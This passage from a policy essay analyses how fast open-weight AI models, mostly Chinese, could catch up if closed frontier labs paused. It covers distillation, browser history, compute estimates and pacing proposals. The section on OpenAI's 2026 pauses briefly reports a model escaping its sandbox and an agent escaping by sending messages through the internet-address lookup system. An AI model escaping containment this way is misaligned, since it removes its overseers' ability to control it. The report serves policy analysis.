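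There is also good evidence that distillation is not the main reason open models keep up. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that developers mostly use a teacher's answers early in post-training, to show a model how to reason or to introduce it to an unfamiliar subject. Training then relies increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers cannot replace them. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and open projects have sometimes had better results with a smaller one.

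The release dates support him. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, GLM-5.2 a week later and Kimi K3 in the middle of July. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably contributed nothing to either model, though both developers could have used older versions of Claude. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 in 64 days, less than the three months Epoch AI allows for a new training run. So Moonshot probably began pretraining before Fable 5.1 was available to copy, even if it later used some of that model's answers.

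Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that answers from frontier models are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main source of Chinese progress. American developers also distil, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Ai2 did so for Olmo 3. Open models are now good enough to distil from as well. The American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

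Nobody has published the most useful experiment, which would be to train a large open model twice, once with answers from closed models and once without, and measure how many more months the second version trails. On current evidence, distillation probably shortens the lag noticeably in particular skills, especially new ones, but open-model developers also seem to need their own pretraining and reinforcement learning to stay within a few months of the leading closed models.

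### Compared with the lags in software

Open-weight models trail the frontier by much less time than most open-source software did. Hadoop took two years to match Google's systems with a prototype and five to match them with a dependable product. Kubernetes appeared about a decade after Borg, and Leela Chess Zero took about 17 months to beat the best conventional engine. The longest recent estimate of a leading open-weight model's lag is eight months.

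But closed AI models improve much faster than most closed software did, so a few months can be a substantial lead. By Mozilla's figures, when open models catch up to where closed models were, the closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. By contrast, Google was still using the same basic design for Borg when Kubernetes came out, and its long lead did not mean that Borg had become several times better.

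Hadoop's two dates also show that matching a test is different from replacing a product. Most AI lags resemble the two-year figure because they are based on when a model first reached a score, and it may take longer before people can rely on the model for the same work. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributed the gap to the tools for running open models rather than to the models' ability. Such tools were also part of the reason Cloutier and colleagues kept using Fable 5.

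The closest match in software may be mixed-integer optimization, where open and commercial solvers both keep improving. The open solver HiGHS has fallen further behind the commercial solver COPT since 2023, whereas open AI models have stayed roughly the same distance behind closed ones. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, also spent years close behind its commercial competitors before it overtook them for good. Open-weight models have led on a few individual tests, such as building websites, but have not yet passed the best closed model on the general indexes.

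## What happens if the closed leaders slow

In most of the cases so far, an open project was chasing closed competitors that kept improving, so they are poor evidence about what a follower does once the leader stops. Oracle gave up on Solaris, but by then Linux had taken most of its market. Microsoft's web browser is a more useful case, because Microsoft nearly stopped improving it while it was far ahead and its open competitor was still struggling.

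### Internet Explorer after 2001

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 and included it with Windows XP that October. At the peak, about 95 percent of people on the web used Internet Explorer. Microsoft moved many of the browser's developers to other work, and in May 2003 one of its managers said new versions would come only with new versions of Windows. The next version of Windows was years away. Internet Explorer 7 came out in October 2006, more than five years after version 6. In between, Microsoft mostly fixed security faults, though it added a pop-up blocker in 2004.

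Firefox, the open browser that benefited, grew out of Netscape's closed browser, which had lost to Internet Explorer. Netscape published its browser's source code in March 1998, and the developers soon decided to rewrite the engine, the part that turns a page's code into what the user sees. The rewritten browser, Mozilla, did not reach version 1.0 until June 2002. If Microsoft had kept releasing roughly one major version a year, Mozilla might never have caught up. A few Mozilla developers then used the same code to make a smaller, faster browser, released as Firefox 1.0 in November 2004, a little over three years after Internet Explorer 6.

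Much of what people liked about Firefox, such as tabs and pop-up blocking, had appeared first in smaller closed browsers such as NetCaptor and Opera. Firefox's developers therefore still had closed products to learn from after the biggest one stopped improving. They also went further. Firefox let anyone write extensions, and one of these, Firebug (2006), let programmers inspect and change a page while it was running. Every major browser later built in similar tools. Also in 2006, a Mozilla developer demonstrated 3D graphics inside a web page, which led to the WebGL standard. By then, people from Mozilla, Apple and Opera had begun extending the language of web pages, in work that became HTML5. Apple's canvas element, which lets a page draw pictures, reached Firefox in 2005 and Internet Explorer in 2011.

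The Mozilla project therefore did not run out of ideas when it no longer had a leader to follow, although companies supplied some of the ideas and nearly all of the money. AOL, which had bought Netscape, paid most of the developers until July 2003, when it laid many of them off and promised $2 million to a new Mozilla Foundation. Google then became the main sponsor. Mozilla's revenue rose from about $6 million in 2004 to $53 million in 2005 and $67 million in 2006. About 85 percent of the 2006 total came from Google, which paid for searches people made in Firefox.

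Google also hired several Firefox developers and released its own browser, Chrome, in September 2008, publishing most of the code as Chromium. Chrome used an open engine that Apple had developed from the engine of a Linux browser, and added a much faster way to run programs inside pages. Chrome overtook Microsoft's Internet Explorer in 2012, by one widely used count. In January 2020 Microsoft released a Chromium-based version of its newer browser, Edge.

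Microsoft stopped developing Internet Explorer because it had no serious competitor, and resumed when Firefox became one. Bill Gates announced version 7 three months after Firefox 1.0 came out, but Microsoft took another 20 months to finish it. Closed AI laboratories would be slowing down for a different reason and with competitors close behind, and a law might prevent them from speeding up again when those competitors caught up.

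### How soon an AI follower would draw level

The figures here are an illustration, not a forecast. Before the slowdown, closed and open developers both make one month's worth of progress each month, and the open ones are *L* months behind. A share *s* of the open developers' pace comes from the closed leaders, through models to distil and examples of what works. If the leaders stop and this help stops with them, the followers draw level after

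*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

Once the followers catch up, the frontier moves at 1 − *s* of its old speed, where *s* is the share of the followers' pace that came from the leaders. If the followers are three months behind and got no help from the leaders, they catch up in three months and the frontier then moves at its old speed. If half their pace came from the leaders, they catch up in six months and the frontier then moves at half its old speed.

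The leaders might only slow down, to a fraction *p* of their old pace. If their help shrinks in proportion, the followers advance at (1 − *s*) + *sp*. Subtracting the leaders' own pace, *p*, shows that the gap closes by (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) each month, so drawing level takes

*L* / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)) months.

For a lag of three months, this gives:

| Share of followers' pace that came from the leaders | Months to draw level if leaders stop | If leaders halve their pace | If leaders slow by a quarter | Speed of the frontier after a full stop |
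|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 12 | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 | 75% |
| 50% | 6 | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| 75% | 12 | 24 | 48 | 25% |

A mild slowdown would help dependent followers very little. If half their pace comes from copying the leaders and the leaders slow by a quarter, the followers would still need two years to catch up. Even then they might not pull ahead, because a developer in front has nobody to copy. If the leaders instead slowed to half speed, both groups would move at the same pace once they were level.

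The table probably overstates how long catching up would take, because the leaders' existing models would still exist after they stopped training new ones. As long as the followers could use those models, they might keep most of their old pace until they caught up, and slow down only after that. In the 50 percent case, catching up would then take three to six months. The speed of the frontier afterwards would be the same.

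This matters for anyone who wants a halt to buy time. Suppose the closed laboratories stopped for a year. If the followers' progress didn't depend on the leaders, the frontier would stand still for three months while they caught up, then advance at its usual pace for nine. The halt would have delayed it by only three months. If half the followers' pace depended on the leaders, the delay would be between seven and a half and nine months.

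Every catch-up time in the table grows in proportion to the lag, which is uncertain. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. A nine-month lag would triple the times in the table. Closed laboratories also have unreleased models, so their lead when they stopped might be longer than released models show.

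### What a 60-to-90-day wait would apply to

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next generation. During the wait, the company could still release the model, and its researchers could go on working with older ones. A few days later, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier. The wait would not necessarily use up that lead, because it would restrict only one use of the new model, though a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei is trying to prevent a loop in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

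Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of the wait in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He estimates that it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months, though these are medians of wide ranges.

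If a follower three months behind kept its old pace, it would reach the first milestone a month after the leaders but the second before them. It probably would not keep that pace, because by then AI systems would be doing much of the leaders' research, and a follower with fewer chips could run fewer such systems.

Anthropic's first steps show that a pause can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. The company has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. Lifland calculates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait, he expects it to delay the same two milestones by more, about two and four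 weeks.

The effect on open developers would depend on who has to wait to use new models. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes rules that delay only a company's own use of its models from rules that also delay its customers' use. If only the company had to wait, a competitor could pay for access to a new model and use it for AI research before the company could. An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai, but it would probably apply to American open developers with frontier models.

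### The case that followers would take over

The best open-weight models come mostly from China, so people usually discuss this as a contest between countries. Those who expect Chinese laboratories to take the lead point to their skill and to how much they share. Lambert thinks China is the most likely place for a discovery that lets open models win, because many laboratories there build on each other's published work and have close ties to universities. American researchers also exchange ideas, but often in private conversations with friends at other companies, so new methods can spread and become standard faster in China. Some Chinese models have also matched closed models so soon after those models appeared that copying can't be the main explanation.

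Anthropic also takes the possibility seriously. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States leaves loopholes in its chip controls and Chinese companies catch up with the frontier. Anthropic wants tighter controls and would gain from them, but in its scenario the Chinese companies' progress depends on access to computing power, not on having a leader to follow.

However, a Chinese laboratory that took the lead might well stop publishing its weights. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its best model, and if the closed leaders halted, their followers would have a much more valuable product to sell.

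### The case that they would stall

The opposite view is that the followers depend on the leaders. An essay called *America First* describes a simplified picture in which American laboratories do the original research and Chinese ones distil the results. If that picture is accurate, Chinese laboratories can keep up in a race but would not necessarily take over if public American models stopped improving. Lambert partly agrees. In February 2026 he thought that distillation probably explained a large but declining portion of open models' ability to keep up, and that overtaking would take a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold cut in training costs.

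Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China as deliberately following the AI leaders, a strategy observers call "fast follow". China is working to catch up in chip production, and its best chance of leading is in applications such as manufacturing. A country with this plan may be less interested in rushing to the frontier alone.

Computing power is the easier obstacle to measure. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the computers could use, and combined this with records of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation,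 with a combined capacity equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 14 times as much capacity.

If every chip worked on one run at a quarter of its peak speed, Horinger would need more than nine months to repeat the training of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, while Colossus 2 would need about three weeks. But Horinger probably serves many customers, so no single laboratory could use all of it.

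Chinese chips alone will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's Horinger site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures implies that Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

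But comparing two buildings leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2's, though spread over many sites and companies. The American government can also cut off rented capacity more easily than chips Huawei has made itself.

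Avi Parrack's estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) come closer to showing how fast a follower could move alone, which the illustration needs. He puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one overall, and at about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. More chips allow more experiments at once, but researchers must still wait for some results before planning the next tests. He therefore thinks a laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a rival with equally capable AI might do research only about 1.9 times as fast.

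By this estimate, a Chinese laboratory that had caught up would advance at about 53 percent (1 / 1.9) of the old leader's speed, close to the 50 percent row in the table. The match is rough and partly coincidental. A follower whose computing power kept growing as fast as before could in principle keep its old pace without any help.

Both positions could be right, because Chinese laboratories could take the lead within a few months and then advance much more slowly than the American ones used to. On current evidence, this seems the most likely result if the American ones stopped completely, as long as the Chinese laboratories could still buy or rent chips. Firefox kept improving after Microsoft stopped improving its browser, but it could do so on a budget that would not pay for a month of Anthropic's computing.

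A partial slowdown would leave the leaders much better placed. Parrack argues that American laboratories could devote part of their computing power to safety and security and still match Chinese research speed. Amodei is similarly confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises him as arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But Lifland thinks making very powerful AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China.

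### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has paused training of its most advanced models twice, but neither pause is much of a test of what happens if the closed leaders slow. In August, an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it, and OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after an agent escaped by sending messages through the system that looks up internet addresses (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The second pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

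Eleven days is about an eighth of the 93-day lag, so even followers who needed no help would have closed only that much of the gap. A single new release can change the measured lag by more. The pauses don't explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag at its release in November than Kimi K3 had in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from Anthropic, so OpenAI's schedule did not set its lag.

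Open developers also lost very little help from the closed leaders during the September pause. The pause affected only OpenAI's internal work, and ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers ran normally, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Open developers could keep using OpenAI's public models and learn from the new ones that Anthropic and Google were still releasing. According to the same report, Anthropic had paused some non-essential training, but this was not a general halt.

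For a real test, all the leading closed laboratories would have to stop for longer than the open models' lag plus the time it takes to train a new model. If each is about three months, the halt would have to last more than six months. Researchers could then see whether open models passed the last closed ones on private tests, and whether they kept improving at the same rate afterwards.
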